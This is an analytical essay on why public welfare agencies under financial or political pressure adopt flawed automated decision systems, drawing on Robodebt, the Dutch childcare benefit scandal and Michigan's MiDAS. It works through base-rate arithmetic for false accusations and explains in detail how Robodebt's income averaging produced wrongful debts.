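# Algorithmic systems adopted by financially or politically distressed public agencies

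## What counts as a distressed agency and a failed system

Public agencies use software to decide who receives a benefit, who must repay one and whose claim an official should review. Any software that makes or strongly shapes such decisions counts as an algorithmic system, whether it follows fixed rules or a model learned from data. Some of the worst known failures of these systems occurred in agencies short of money, staff or political standing, and three of these failures are unusually well documented.

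Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, divided welfare recipients' yearly earnings evenly across fortnights. If the resulting average was higher than the income a recipient had reported for a fortnight, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income. The government launched it to save billions and wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

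The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefit, sometimes over tiny mistakes (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), attributes the failures partly to budget cuts and a hardened political climate.

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr) links the adoption of MiDAS to the recession, which left the agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010.

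Three failures at agencies short of money do not show that the shortage caused them. Agencies are often short of money, and the shortage may be just as common where systems worked. Testing for a causal link requires defining distress without reference to how the system turned out, and failure without reference to the agency's finances.

### Distress, dated before adoption

An agency is in financial distress if it has to deal with a deficit, debt, funding cut or loss of staff when it adopts a system. It is in political distress if a scandal, hostile campaign or imposed savings target threatens the agency or its minister at that time. An agency can be in both kinds of distress at once.

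The main danger is hindsight. After a scandal, investigators go looking for the pressures behind it, and they will usually find some. The Dutch inquiry's "hardened political and social climate" may well be a fair description, but nobody convened a parliamentary inquiry into the agencies whose systems caused no trouble, so the phrase cannot sort one group from the other. Budgets, staffing figures, audit reports and newspaper stories exist for both groups, and they carry dates. A simple coding rule can use them:

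- Take as the adoption date the day the agency or cabinet committed itself, by signing a contract or approving the measure.
- Look back two years. Code financial distress if a document from that window records a deficit, a debt, a funding cut or a loss of staff. Code political distress if one records a scandal, a hostile campaign or a savings target imposed from outside.
- Where the documents are missing, code "unknown" rather than "no".
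- Have someone do the coding who does not know how the system fared.

The choice of adoption date can change whether an agency counts as distressed. Carr cites a January 2011 Michigan House of Representatives memo on the solvency of the state's unemployment insurance and the interest it owed, which is the kind of document the rule requires. If the contract was signed in 2011 or 2012, counting back from the signing would put the memo inside the window. Counting back from 2013, when the wrongful accusations began, would almost certainly leave it out.

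The rule also has to exclude some things that look like distress. An agency does not count as distressed just because it expected the system to save money, since every system sold on savings would then qualify. Permanent budget pressure does not count either. In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) describe American local governments as squeezed for decades between shrinking transfers from higher levels of government and legal limits on their own taxes. They think this makes software sold as a way to do more with less attractive. If they are right, the attraction exists nearly everywhere and cannot explain why only some systems failed, so the rule requires a dated event.

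The two-year window is a judgement call. It is long enough to include at least one annual budget and short enough that the agency is probably still under pressure. A careful study would repeat the coding with windows of one year and four years. It would also record the size of each cut, because a yes-or-no code treats a cut of half a percent the same as the loss of a fifth of the staff.

### Choosing whom to check and deciding who owes

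Levy and colleagues use "algorithm" to cover both machine learning and explicitly programmed rules. This breadth is necessary because a definition limited to machine learning would exclude Robodebt, whose core calculation was a division by 26. Levy and colleagues recount that a New York City task force spent its first several months failing to agree on what it was studying, including whether a spreadsheet counted.

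Much of the software in these cases starts from data matching, which means comparing records held by two bodies to find people whose entries disagree. In 1977 the American welfare department compared the federal payroll with the list of people receiving family welfare payments, to find government employees drawing money they were not due. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, issued its *Guidelines on data matching in Australian Government administration* in 2014, the year before Robodebt began. The guidelines define a "match" to include a meaningful discrepancy between two records. A discrepancy is a reason to check further, because the two records may cover different periods or define income differently, or one may be out of date.

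The software may then apply a fixed rule or a risk score. A fixed rule applies one formula to every discrepancy. Auditors can read the formula, but any mistake in it recurs in every case it touches. A risk score is a number estimating how likely a person or claim is to be wrong or fraudulent, and agencies use it to choose which cases to check. Officials can write the scoring formula by hand or have a computer derive it from past cases with known outcomes. Britain's benefits department, the Department for Work and Pensions, uses a computer-derived formula in its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which assesses requests for an advance on a first benefit payment before any money goes out. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the department found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control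 sample. The model also sent too many older claimants and foreign nationals for review.

Any of these tools can be used to select people for checking or to determine who owes money, and that choice matters more to the claimant than the technique. When a tool is used to select people, an official gathers evidence on each flagged file, and the claimant owes nothing unless the official finds something. The output of a tool used to determine who owes money stands as a debt or a finding of fraud until the claimant disproves it. Robodebt was used in this second way, with the agency inviting people to rebut the inference drawn from their averaged income and demanding money from those who failed to.

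Since 1988, American federal law has required agencies to independently verify the results of a computer match before cutting or stopping a federal benefit, and to give the person notice and time to contest the finding (Ortiz, 2022, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*). A House committee wrote in 1990 that nobody should lose a benefit simply for turning up as a "raw hit". However, an agency's internal data board can waive verification for certain basic data if it has high confidence in their accuracy.

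In practice, a tool for choosing cases can become a tool for deciding them, even if nobody changes the code. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias, and an official who approves every flag leaves the decision to the tool.

### How often an accusation is wrong

The false accusation rate is the share of a system's accusations or debts that prove wrong on full review. It can be high even for software that seems accurate, because honest claimants far outnumber dishonest ones.

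Take 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 cheat. A system flags 160 of the cheats. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,800 honest claimants, which is 490 people. That makes 650 flags, and 490 of them, about three quarters, fall on the innocent. If the agency turns each flag into an accusation, its false accusation rate is 75 percent. Yet the system has sorted 9,470 of the 10,000 people correctly, and a minister could call it 95 percent accurate without telling a lie. (A system that flagged nobody would score 98.)

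In general, let p be the share of claimants who cheat, d the share of cheats whom the system flags and f the share of honest claimants whom it flags. The innocent share of all flags is then

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

With cheating at 10 percent instead of 2, the same system's figure falls from 75 percent to 36. Cutting f from 5 percent to 1, with cheating still at 2 percent, brings it to 38. So nobody can judge a system's stated accuracy without the base rate, p, and to estimate p an agency has to sample claims whether or not the software flagged them. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes how Britain's benefits department uses statistical sampling to measure fraud and error in five or six benefits each year. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports the resulting estimate for 2024-25, which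 was that 3.3 percent of benefit spending was overpaid, and 9.7 percent in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. These are shares of money, not of people, and they include honest mistakes, but they suggest that the 2 percent in the example is not absurdly low.

Britain has used a risk score to flag housing benefit claims that may be wrong. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that 64 percent of the claims flagged as high risk in a pilot were wrong, compared with 37, 34 and 37 percent over the next three years. About two thirds of the claims flagged in those three years were therefore correct. Council staff reviewed each claim before changing anything, so most of these flags led to a needless investigation rather than a false debt.

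The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a tribunal or reviewer overturns. Unlike the false accusation rate, it covers only people who appeal. Suppose the agency in the example sends a debt notice to all 650 people, 65 appeal and 59 win. The reversal rate is 91 percent, while the false accusation rate is still 75 percent. The agency could truthfully announce that tribunals had overturned only 9 percent of its debts, but that figure treats everyone who didn't appeal as owing the debt. People who appeal may have better records or more money than the rest, or they may simply have opened the letter. A high reversal rate is therefore a good warning sign, but it doesn't reliably measure how many accusations are false.

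### Three outcomes, and the records that show them

Oversight means checks by lawyers, managers, auditors, ombudsmen, courts or parliament that can stop or change a system. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) adopts a model in which someone gives an account of a decision to a forum, such as a court or an auditor, and the forum can impose consequences. On that model, oversight is weak if no forum examined the decision, if the forum received a false or partial account, or if it could not or would not act on a true one. Counting oversight bodies does not show whether they received false or partial accounts. For example, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that Australia's Ombudsman found Robodebt consistent with legislation in April 2017, and concludes that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation.

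The records to look for are legal advice, submissions to ministers, tribunal rulings and correspondence with watchdogs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, that a department leaving such advice in draft record its reasons within three months, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of its dealings with an agency under investigation. These recommendations make a fair checklist for the search. Cobbe and colleagues point out that staff often fail to record things because it never occurs to them that anyone will need the record, so a missing document may mean that a check wasn't done or only that nobody recorded it.

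An agency overclaims when it states savings, accuracy or legality beyond what its evidence supported at the time. Showing this requires a document containing the claim and another showing what evidence the agency had on the same date, such as costing assumptions, pilot results or legal advice. A claim that later proves wrong is not overclaiming if the evidence supported it when it was made. The British department adopted its housing benefit score based on a pilot result of 64 percent, so it had evidence for that number, even though the first year's result was 37 percent. Repeating the 64 percent figure after that first-year result would have been overclaiming.

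Harm means wrongful debts, penalties and stopped payments, and their consequences. The best evidence of how many decisions were wrong is a review of every decision or of a random sample. Refund ledgers and settlements are the next best evidence, but they omit people who never came forward. The wage garnishments and foreclosures that Carr describes in Michigan are more likely to appear in court files than in the agency's data.

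Whether a needless investigation counts as harm is open to dispute. The OAIC guidelines put starting an investigation that might lead to detrimental action in the same class as cutting a benefit. But Britain's information commissioner looked at algorithms in 11 local authorities and reported no evidence of harm or financial detriment to claimants, a finding the Guardian reported alongside its figure of 200,000 people wrongly flagged. It is sensible to count investigations and wrongful debts separately, because a combined total would make a mediocre risk score look as harmful as Robodebt.

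### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the evidence concerns scandals. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a working public employment system, notes that few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems exist. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists government-benefits disputes, including all three main cases, and *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) collects algorithms that their owners abandoned. Because both cover only failures, they cannot show how often the same conditions lead to good outcomes.

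| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why distress might lead to bad systems, and why it might not | Which effect is larger in practice |
| Official inquiries | Who knew what, and when | Whether agencies without a scandal behaved differently |
| Court and audit records | Whether a system broke the law, and sometimes its error rate | Anything nobody sued over or audited |
| Financial records | Promised savings against money collected and refunded | Why anyone believed the promise |
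| Comparison cases | That distress can end well, or comfort badly | How often either happens |
| Surveys and case collections | Whether distress and adoption or failure go together, if the sample includes successes | What caused what |
| Experiments | Whether human review or advance testing catches errors | How staff behave when their budget depends on the answer |

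## Why distress might lead to bad systems, and why it might not

Most theories of how organisations behave under pressure come from studies of private firms and predate automated welfare. They differ on whether pressure makes managers more cautious or more reckless, and either could lead to a bad algorithmic system.

### Caution, search and gambling

One view is that distress makes organisations rigid, an effect that Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton named threat-rigidity in 1981. By a threat they meant a situation in which people see harm coming to their vital interests, as Amabile and Conti (1999) summarise it. According to Van der Voet's *Organizational decline and innovation in public organizations* (2018), managers under threat take in less information, liken the problem to one they have met before and choose a solution they already know. Decisions also move to the top, procedures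 become more standardised and everyone concentrates on doing the same things more cheaply. A welfare agency behaving this way would take a check it already runs, such as comparing tax records with benefit claims, and remove the staff work from it. The front-line staff and lawyers most likely to spot a problem would probably have little say.

Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described what managers do when results fall below the level they aim for. They start looking for a fix near the symptom and stop at the first option that seems satisfactory. If the symptom is a budget gap, the search can end with the first proposal that closes the gap on paper. Unless a lawyer or auditor insists, nobody has to ask whether the proposal is lawful or how often the system will wrongly accuse people.

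The argument that distress makes agencies reckless rests on Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). In one experiment, 92 percent of participants preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reported that studies consistently find many people willing to risk a bigger loss, even a likely one, to avoid a certain one. A minister who faces a certain cut, and hears of a barely tested system that might make it unnecessary, has a similar choice. But the participants were choosing about their own losses, while much of the loss from a failed debt system falls on claimants. Being able to gamble with other people's money would probably be enough to explain the minister's risk-taking without prospect theory.

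The evidence from firms is mixed. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies in which performance below target affected a firm's risk-taking, with four showing an increase and two a decrease. They then followed 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, treating factory expansion as the risky decision because shipyards are specialised and hard to dispose of. As performance fell further below target, small firms took fewer risks, while large firms took more or did not change. Audia and Greve argue that a bad year makes managers at a small firm focus on the danger of failure, so they protect what is left. Managers at a large firm, which can survive several bad years, focus on the missed target.

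If government works the same way, a national welfare department that cannot go bankrupt will take risks and a small agency facing abolition will not, but the evidence for this comes from only eleven shipbuilders. *Performance and Management in the Public Sector* (2017), which used surveys of US federal employees from 2011 and 2013, found that public managers were less likely to take risks when they were just meeting expectations than when they were falling short of them or exceeding them. The study counted encouraging innovation or giving staff discretion as risk-taking, and both are milder than sending out untested debt notices. If the pattern holds for software, though, agencies that are doing well take risks too, and comparing them with distressed ones might show little difference.

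An experiment on public officials supports the view that distress makes them more rigid. In *Decision-Makers' Generation of Policy Solutions amidst Negative Performance*, Van der Voet and Lems (2022) asked a nationally representative sample of local government decision-makers to propose solutions to a policy problem, and tested how bad news about the budget affected the proposals. Policy experts rated the solutions as less creative after bad news. The officials also put more weight on monitoring and efficiency, and less on collaboration. An automated debt scheme could fairly be described in similar terms, as more monitoring and less consultation in the name of efficiency. But the officials only proposed solutions and didn't buy any systems, and an uncreative proposal can still be safe.

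George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) argue in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* that rigidity and risk-taking are responses to different threats. Managers who expect to lose resources try unconventional things, such as new budgeting practices at a university facing a loss of funding, while those who expect to lose control of events do what others consider proper. These threats correspond roughly to financial and political distress, so a deficit would push an agency towards a novel system, and a scandal would push it towards copying whatever respected agencies use. When managers cannot tell which threat they face, George and colleagues expect a mismatch between the organisation's real changes and its outward gestures.

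After the fact, though, a failed system can count as evidence for either theory. Robodebt can be read as rigidity, because the agency was already comparing tax and benefit records and wanted to do it for less money, or as a gamble, because the agency used an average in place of evidence of what people had earned each fortnight. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of work on threat-rigidity and found that researchers often invoke the theory without keeping to its assumptions. The theory will fit almost any scandal until researchers clarify which threats produce rigid responses, as the review also urges.

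### What cutbacks remove

Charles Levine's articles of the late 1970s began the study of cutback management, or how public managers shrink an organisation. Managers can cut every department by the same share or choose targets. Equal cuts look fair and avoid conflict, but, as Van der Voet explains, they leave fewer resources for the same tasks. An agency that must process the same number of claims with a tenth fewer staff has an obvious use for software.

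Targeted cuts carry a different risk, because managers may aim them at the departments least able to resist. In a welfare agency, those could well be the legal, audit and quality-control teams, which bring in no money and have no public following. Levine similarly observed in 1979 that agencies hire analysts and build information systems in good years, when they barely use them, then lose them in the bad years when they need them.

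This theory seems the most useful of the organisational ones here, because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind and can be tested against staffing records. It also allows for a delay between the distress and the purchase. An agency might lose its lawyers in one budget and buy a system four years later, when its finances look healthy but nobody left can assess it. The two-year window for coding distress would miss that case.

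How managers make cuts may matter as much as how large the cuts are. Van der Voet proposes that innovation is more likely to survive when managers target the cuts and involve employees and outsiders than when they spread the cuts evenly and decide privately. These propositions have not yet been tested. If they are right, two agencies with identical deficits could end up with very different software.

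### Promises, blame and revenue

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the forecast in almost nine out of ten, by an average of 28 percent across all the projects, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They reasoned that honest errors would fall on both sides and that forecasters would learn from them, so they concluded that promoters were misrepresenting the figures to get projects approved. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation. The inference isn't conclusive, because sincere optimism also produces errors in one direction.

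The theory of strategic misrepresentation easily applies to software that an agency justifies to its treasury by expected savings. An agency that has to save a certain amount has a reason to forecast that amount. But promoters compete for approval in good years too, so strategic misrepresentation should lead to overclaiming nearly everywhere. Distress would add to it only by raising the stakes or by reducing the number of people who check the figures.

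Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials avoid blame by managing appearances, handing responsibility to someone else and adopting procedures that leave little room for personal fault. An algorithmic system can help with all three. The minister can announce a crackdown, the agency can point to its contractor, and the official who followed the formula made no judgement to criticise. This explanation fits political distress best. An agency under attack for paying fraudsters has more to fear from another undeserved payment than from a false accusation, because the people falsely accused are scattered and often poor. Blame avoidance could also explain why a bad system keeps running. Stopping it means admitting a mistake, so the agency may prefer to settle individual complaints quietly and avoid a ruling that would apply to other cases.

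Traffic fines are better evidence that a shortage of money changes how governments treat individuals. Thomas Garrett and Gary Wagner, in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (2009), followed North Carolina counties over time. The number of tickets rose significantly in the year after a county's revenue fell, but did not drop after revenue rose. Michael Makowsky and Thomas Stratmann, in *Political Economy at Any Speed* (2009), studied speeding stops in Massachusetts. Local officers were more likely to issue a fine in towns that had reached the legal limit on property taxes. They were also more likely to fine drivers who lived far away and would have more trouble contesting a ticket.

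The US Justice Department's 2015 investigation of the police in Ferguson, Missouri, shows how a city's need for revenue can put pressure on its police. In 2010 the finance director cited a shortfall in sales tax and warned the police chief that ticket writing needed to rise. For the 2015 financial year, the city budgeted for fines and fees to bring in $3.09 million of its $13.26 million in general revenue.

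None of this proves that the tickets were wrong, since a driver who gets a ticket because the town needs money may still have been speeding. In a later paper, *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2011), Makowsky and Stratmann found that the extra tickets in cash-strapped towns made the roads safer. Welfare claimants are in more danger than drivers, because an agency can raise more money by lowering its standard of proof, for example by letting an inferred debt stand until the claimant disproves it. But a welfare agency may have to pass the money it recovers to the treasury, while a town keeps its fines. The revenue motive should therefore be strongest where recoveries count towards the agency's own savings target.

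### Reasons to expect no effect, or the opposite

Before new software saves an agency any money, the agency must pay a contractor, clean up its data and release experienced staff to explain the work, all of which is easier with money and staff to spare. Van der Voet judges that the evidence, though scarce, more strongly supports the view that distress makes organisations rigid than the view that it makes them inventive, in both the public and private sectors. If so, distressed agencies would be expected to adopt fewer new systems. Their claimants might then face less algorithmic harm overall, even if the few systems the agencies did buy were worse. This possibility is easy to overlook because agencies that buy no systems don't appear in lists of algorithmic scandals.

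Rigidity can also protect people. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that Staw and colleagues thought it might be functional, and that later writers portrayed it as harmful. An agency that sticks to a familiar, lawful procedure through a crisis may avoid a disastrous purchase.

Scarcity may also bring closer scrutiny. When an agency in deficit asks for money, a finance ministry has good reason to check the request line by line, and auditors have reason to examine a budget that doesn't balance. But they may overlook false debts, because a finance ministry mainly wants to know whether the savings will arrive, and false debts that people pay count as savings until a court orders refunds. A purely financial check could therefore favour a system that makes more false accusations. The Robodebt royal commission addressed this gap by recommending that budget proposals include any legal advice on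 the need for new legislation. Without a requirement like this, extra scrutiny from a finance ministry probably does little to protect claimants.

### When there is less to hand out

Two mathematical papers from 2026 study shortages of what an agency distributes. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of allocating a fixed number of places: strict ranking, where the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, and weighting, where each category gets a fixed share. When places are very scarce, strict ranking can make the ratio between two groups' chances swing sharply, because a few extra places greatly improve a chance that was close to zero. Weighting keeps that ratio nearly constant until some category has all the places it needs.

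Moon and Guha illustrate this with shelter data from a large North American city, assuming that families rank above single adults and that housing is available for 5 percent. Refugees, who are more often in families, then have a 5.5 percent chance of housing, compared with 4.4 percent for everyone else. Moon and Guha calculate that a refugee's chance is 26 percent higher, and that weighting cuts the difference to 13 percent.

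Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, extend the argument to scores. Suppose an agency selects everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff t. Two groups differ by Δ in average risk, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how faithfully the score ranks people by their true risk. Let D be the first group's chance of selection divided by the second's. For high cutoffs,

ln D ≈ tρΔ + a constant.

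Fewer places mean a higher cutoff, so scarcity and accuracy multiply each other's effect on the ratio. In a simulation with Δ = 0.5, selecting the top 5 percent takes in 7.4 percent of one group and 2.6 percent of the other, a ratio of 2.8. Selecting half the population in the same set-up would take in about 60 and 40 percent, a ratio of only 1.5. (The absolute gap moves the other way, from 20 percentage points down to 5.)

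A budget cut can therefore make a system more lopsided in relative terms even if nobody changes the software. Moon and colleagues propose that agencies report the ratio at several budget levels as a stress test, which would cost little. Their tests add noise to risk scores built from Toronto child welfare files and American cancer records, so they show the arithmetic of rationing but not how an agency behaves under pressure. A high ratio also isn't necessarily unfair, since one group may really be at greater risk.

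The models apply to false accusations only where an agency can check a limited number of people. An agency that has few investigators and uses a risk score to choose their cases must set a high cutoff. The checks then fall on the likeliest cases, and more heavily on whichever group scores higher, but the shortage of investigators also limits how many people come under suspicion. Automated accusation removes that limit. Once Robodebt could send out demands without an official gathering evidence on each file, staffing did little to restrict the number of people accused. Losing staff can therefore reduce or multiply accusations, depending on whether the agency still needs staff to make them.

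### Explanations that do without distress

Virginia Eubanks and Philip Alston both emphasise the politics of spending cuts. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Eubanks examined digital tools used for welfare eligibility in Indiana, homeless services in Los Angeles and child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. She argues that such tools continue a long American history of policing the poor, and let governments ration help without debating why there is so little of it. Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, reported to the General Assembly in 2019 that digital welfare had often come with smaller budgets, fewer eligible people and harsher sanctions, while governments presented it as neutral modernisation.

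This "automated austerity" argument resembles the distress theories but differs on what causes what. A government that wants to spend less on the poor creates the shortage and buys the software for the same reason. Distress and harm would then occur together without one causing the other, and giving the agency a bigger administrative budget would not help much. But the accounts behind this argument, like the lists of scandals, mostly cover systems that did harm.

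Paul Henman, who studies digital government at the University of Queensland, has argued that Robodebt was not a technological failure. That must be right in a narrow sense, because the software divided by 26 as instructed, and a clerk doing the same calculation by hand would have produced the same false debts. Technology still explains much of the scale, since reaching 381,000 people by hand would have taken a great many clerks. But people decided to treat an average as proof, and they can make such decisions for reasons unrelated to a deficit.

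Hostility to claimants is the hardest of these reasons to separate from political distress, because a campaign against welfare fraud may both threaten an agency's leaders and express what they already believe. If a hostile government with a comfortable budget runs systems that do just as much harm as those of agencies short of money, the shortage is not the main cause. Harsh law can also do damage without any software. Where the rules make parents repay large sums over tiny mistakes, as some Dutch parents had to, a perfectly accurate system would still ruin people.

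Weak appeal rights allow a system's false accusations to continue, though they do not cause them. Distress may itself weaken appeal rights, if cuts reach legal aid and the tribunals. In that case, comparing only agencies with equally weak appeal rights would hide part of the effect of distress. The influence of vendor salesmanship is similarly hard to separate from that of distress. Vendors will sell to any agency, but one that has lost its own engineers is a poor judge of what it is buying.

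Incompetence is the simplest explanation, and software projects go wrong in rich agencies as well as poor ones. But incompetence should produce mistakes in both directions, with some claimants wrongly accused and others wrongly paid. If nearly all the mistakes favour the agency, incompetence is probably not the only cause. The agency may be trying to extract money, or it may just be quicker to fix the mistakes that cost it money.

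### Predictions that separate the theories

Each prediction below compares distressed agencies with similar agencies that were not in distress, and includes systems that worked.

1. If rigidity or a lack of spare resources dominates, distressed agencies will adopt fewer systems, and those they adopt will mostly automate checks they already ran. If looming losses make officials gamble, distressed agencies will adopt more systems with less piloting, especially large agencies that cannot go under.
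2. If strategic misrepresentation is a general habit, comfortable agencies will overclaim about as often as distressed ones. If distress drives overclaiming, the gap between promised savings and the evidence for them will grow with the sum the agency has to find.
3. On Levine's account, the loss of legal, audit and analytical staff will predict harm better than the size of the deficit does. An agency with a large deficit and its checking staff intact should do about as well as a comfortable one.
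4. A revenue motive implies errors that mostly favour the agency, and more of them where recoveries count towards its own target. Incompetence implies errors in both directions, whoever keeps the money.
5. If blame avoidance matters more than money, an agency attacked for missing fraud will tighten its system and one attacked for false accusations will loosen it, whatever their budgets. If the cause is hostility or a policy of austerity, harm will rise and fall with changes of government and will continue after the agency's own finances recover.

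## Inquiry evidence: Australia's Robodebt scheme

Two inquiries have reconstructed how Robodebt came about. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which held private hearings and published its findings in March 2026. The two bodies drew on many of the same emails and drafts. They agree on most of what happened but disagree about why, and therefore about how far political pressure was to blame.

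### Pressure for savings, and whether it was distress

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered debts, mostly under the name Centrelink. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the law on entitlements.

The Liberal-National coalition won the September 2013 election with budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In July 2014 the social services minister, Kevin Andrews, proposed a committee on recovering money the public owed the government, with data matching and private debt collectors among the options. Scott Morrison took over the portfolio on 23 December 2014 and told an interviewer the next month that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

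Human Services also had far more suspicious cases than its staff could check. An official wrote in a November 2014 email, quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, that data matching had picked out 260,000 people for the 2013-14 financial year and that the department could review about 30,000. Another count found 866,857 uninvestigated discrepancies from the three previous years. Mark Withnell, the department's general manager for business integrity, wrote that a new way of handling them would probably save close to A$1 billion over four years, and that the department might use the money to offset other spending.

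The obvious adoption date for the coding rule is 25 March 2015, when a Cabinet committee approved the scheme, so the two-year window begins in March 2013. The evidence that Human Services was in financial distress is weak. The department's backlog shows that it had too few reviewers for the discrepancies it had found, not that it had lost staff or funding, and the budget problem that ministers wanted to fix was the whole government's. The department's budgets and staffing returns for those two years would settle the question. A coder without them should record financial distress as "unknown".

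Political distress is more debatable, which makes Robodebt a less clear example of distress than its reputation suggests. By 22 January 2015 Morrison had made clear to the public and to the heads of both departments that he intended to find savings in his portfolio, according to a government summary of the royal commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A lenient coder would call that a savings target imposed from outside. But under the definition, the target must also threaten the agency or its minister, and a newly promoted minister looking for savings is not obviously under threat. The billion-dollar estimate came from Human Services itself, six weeks before Morrison arrived. Kathryn Campbell, then the department's secretary (its most senior official), recalled heavy media attention to payments that people might not be eligible for, but that would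 count as a hostile campaign only if the critics were blaming her department and not the recipients.

### From tax record to debt collector

Human Services introduced the scheme in stages. Staff began using averaged income on a large scale in July 2015, while the online platform was still under development, and the full online version started in September 2016. A case then went through these steps:

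1. The tax office gave Human Services the earnings that employers had reported for each recipient, with the period of employment. An employer could simply give the whole financial year as the period.
2. Software compared those earnings with what the recipient had declared each fortnight and picked out people whose figures disagreed.
3. Human Services wrote to the recipient, asking them to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
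4. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the earnings evenly over the stated period. For a full year, it divided them by 26.
5. Where the average for a fortnight exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software inferred an overpayment. The department raised a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty.
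6. The department deducted the debt from current benefits, or required former recipients to agree to a repayment plan. It sent collectors after those who did not respond, and it could take their tax refunds.

Recipients could harm their own case at the fourth step by answering truthfully. Someone who had earned $13,000 in a year and saw $13,000 on the screen would naturally confirm it. Nobody warned them that the department would then treat the money as if it had arrived in equal instalments.

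Many other people never replied to Human Services, which was writing about events up to five years old, often to addresses that former recipients had left. In two 2015 pilots covering 2,600 people, about 60 percent did not respond. The department could therefore have expected averaging to become the usual method. By 27 January 2017, the online system had led to averaged debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through it.

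People who wanted to object had to find old payslips, though the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department had also deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. As a result, people called the general lines and faced long waits, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, quoted in AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*. The private collectors worked on commission, so they earned more when they recovered more, whether or not the person owed the money.

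Data matching and averaging both went back more than 30 years. Under the earlier process, staff selected roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the question, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers used averaging only occasionally, often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their actual earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this had apparently led to few overestimates and few complaints, if any.

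Under Robodebt, a discrepancy in income records was enough on its own to establish a debt. By late 2016, Human Services was sending about 20,000 letters a week. It had once reviewed that many files in a year.

The quality of the cases probably fell as the volume rose. The royal commission pointed out that staff had already reviewed the most promising files from the earlier years and had probably found most of the money. The people left were less likely to owe anything substantial. This means p was lower in the formula given earlier, so a larger share of accusations would be false even if the method had been sound.

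### What averaging does to irregular earnings

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned, derived or received each fortnight, so that people would get help in the fortnights they had no work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with that law.

A person might earn $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, lose the job, and then draw benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. The employer reports $13,000 for the financial year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives $500 a fortnight, even for the 13 in which the person truthfully declared no earnings.

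Suppose, for illustration, that the rules cut benefits by half of any income above $100 a fortnight. An averaged income of $500 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by half of $400, or $200. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $2,600 in all, and a 10 percent penalty brings the demand to $2,860. The person owes nothing, because they earned none of the income while on benefits. If the employer had reported that the job lasted only 13 fortnights, averaging over those fortnights would have given the correct income of $1,000 a fortnight and no debt.

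Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case helped end the scheme, fit this pattern almost exactly. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. Human Services spread her wages over the whole year.

Averaging can also favour the recipient. Suppose the same person had received benefits all year while working in alternate fortnights. The correct reduction would be half of $900, or $450, in each of the 13 working fortnights, for a total of $5,850. Averaging gives 26 reductions of $200, or $5,200, which implies that the person was underpaid by $650 over the year. But a department that counts only the fortnights in which the average exceeds the declared income would still send a bill for $2,600. The harm therefore depends on how long people stay on benefits and whether the department subtracts the errors in their favour from the errors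 against them.

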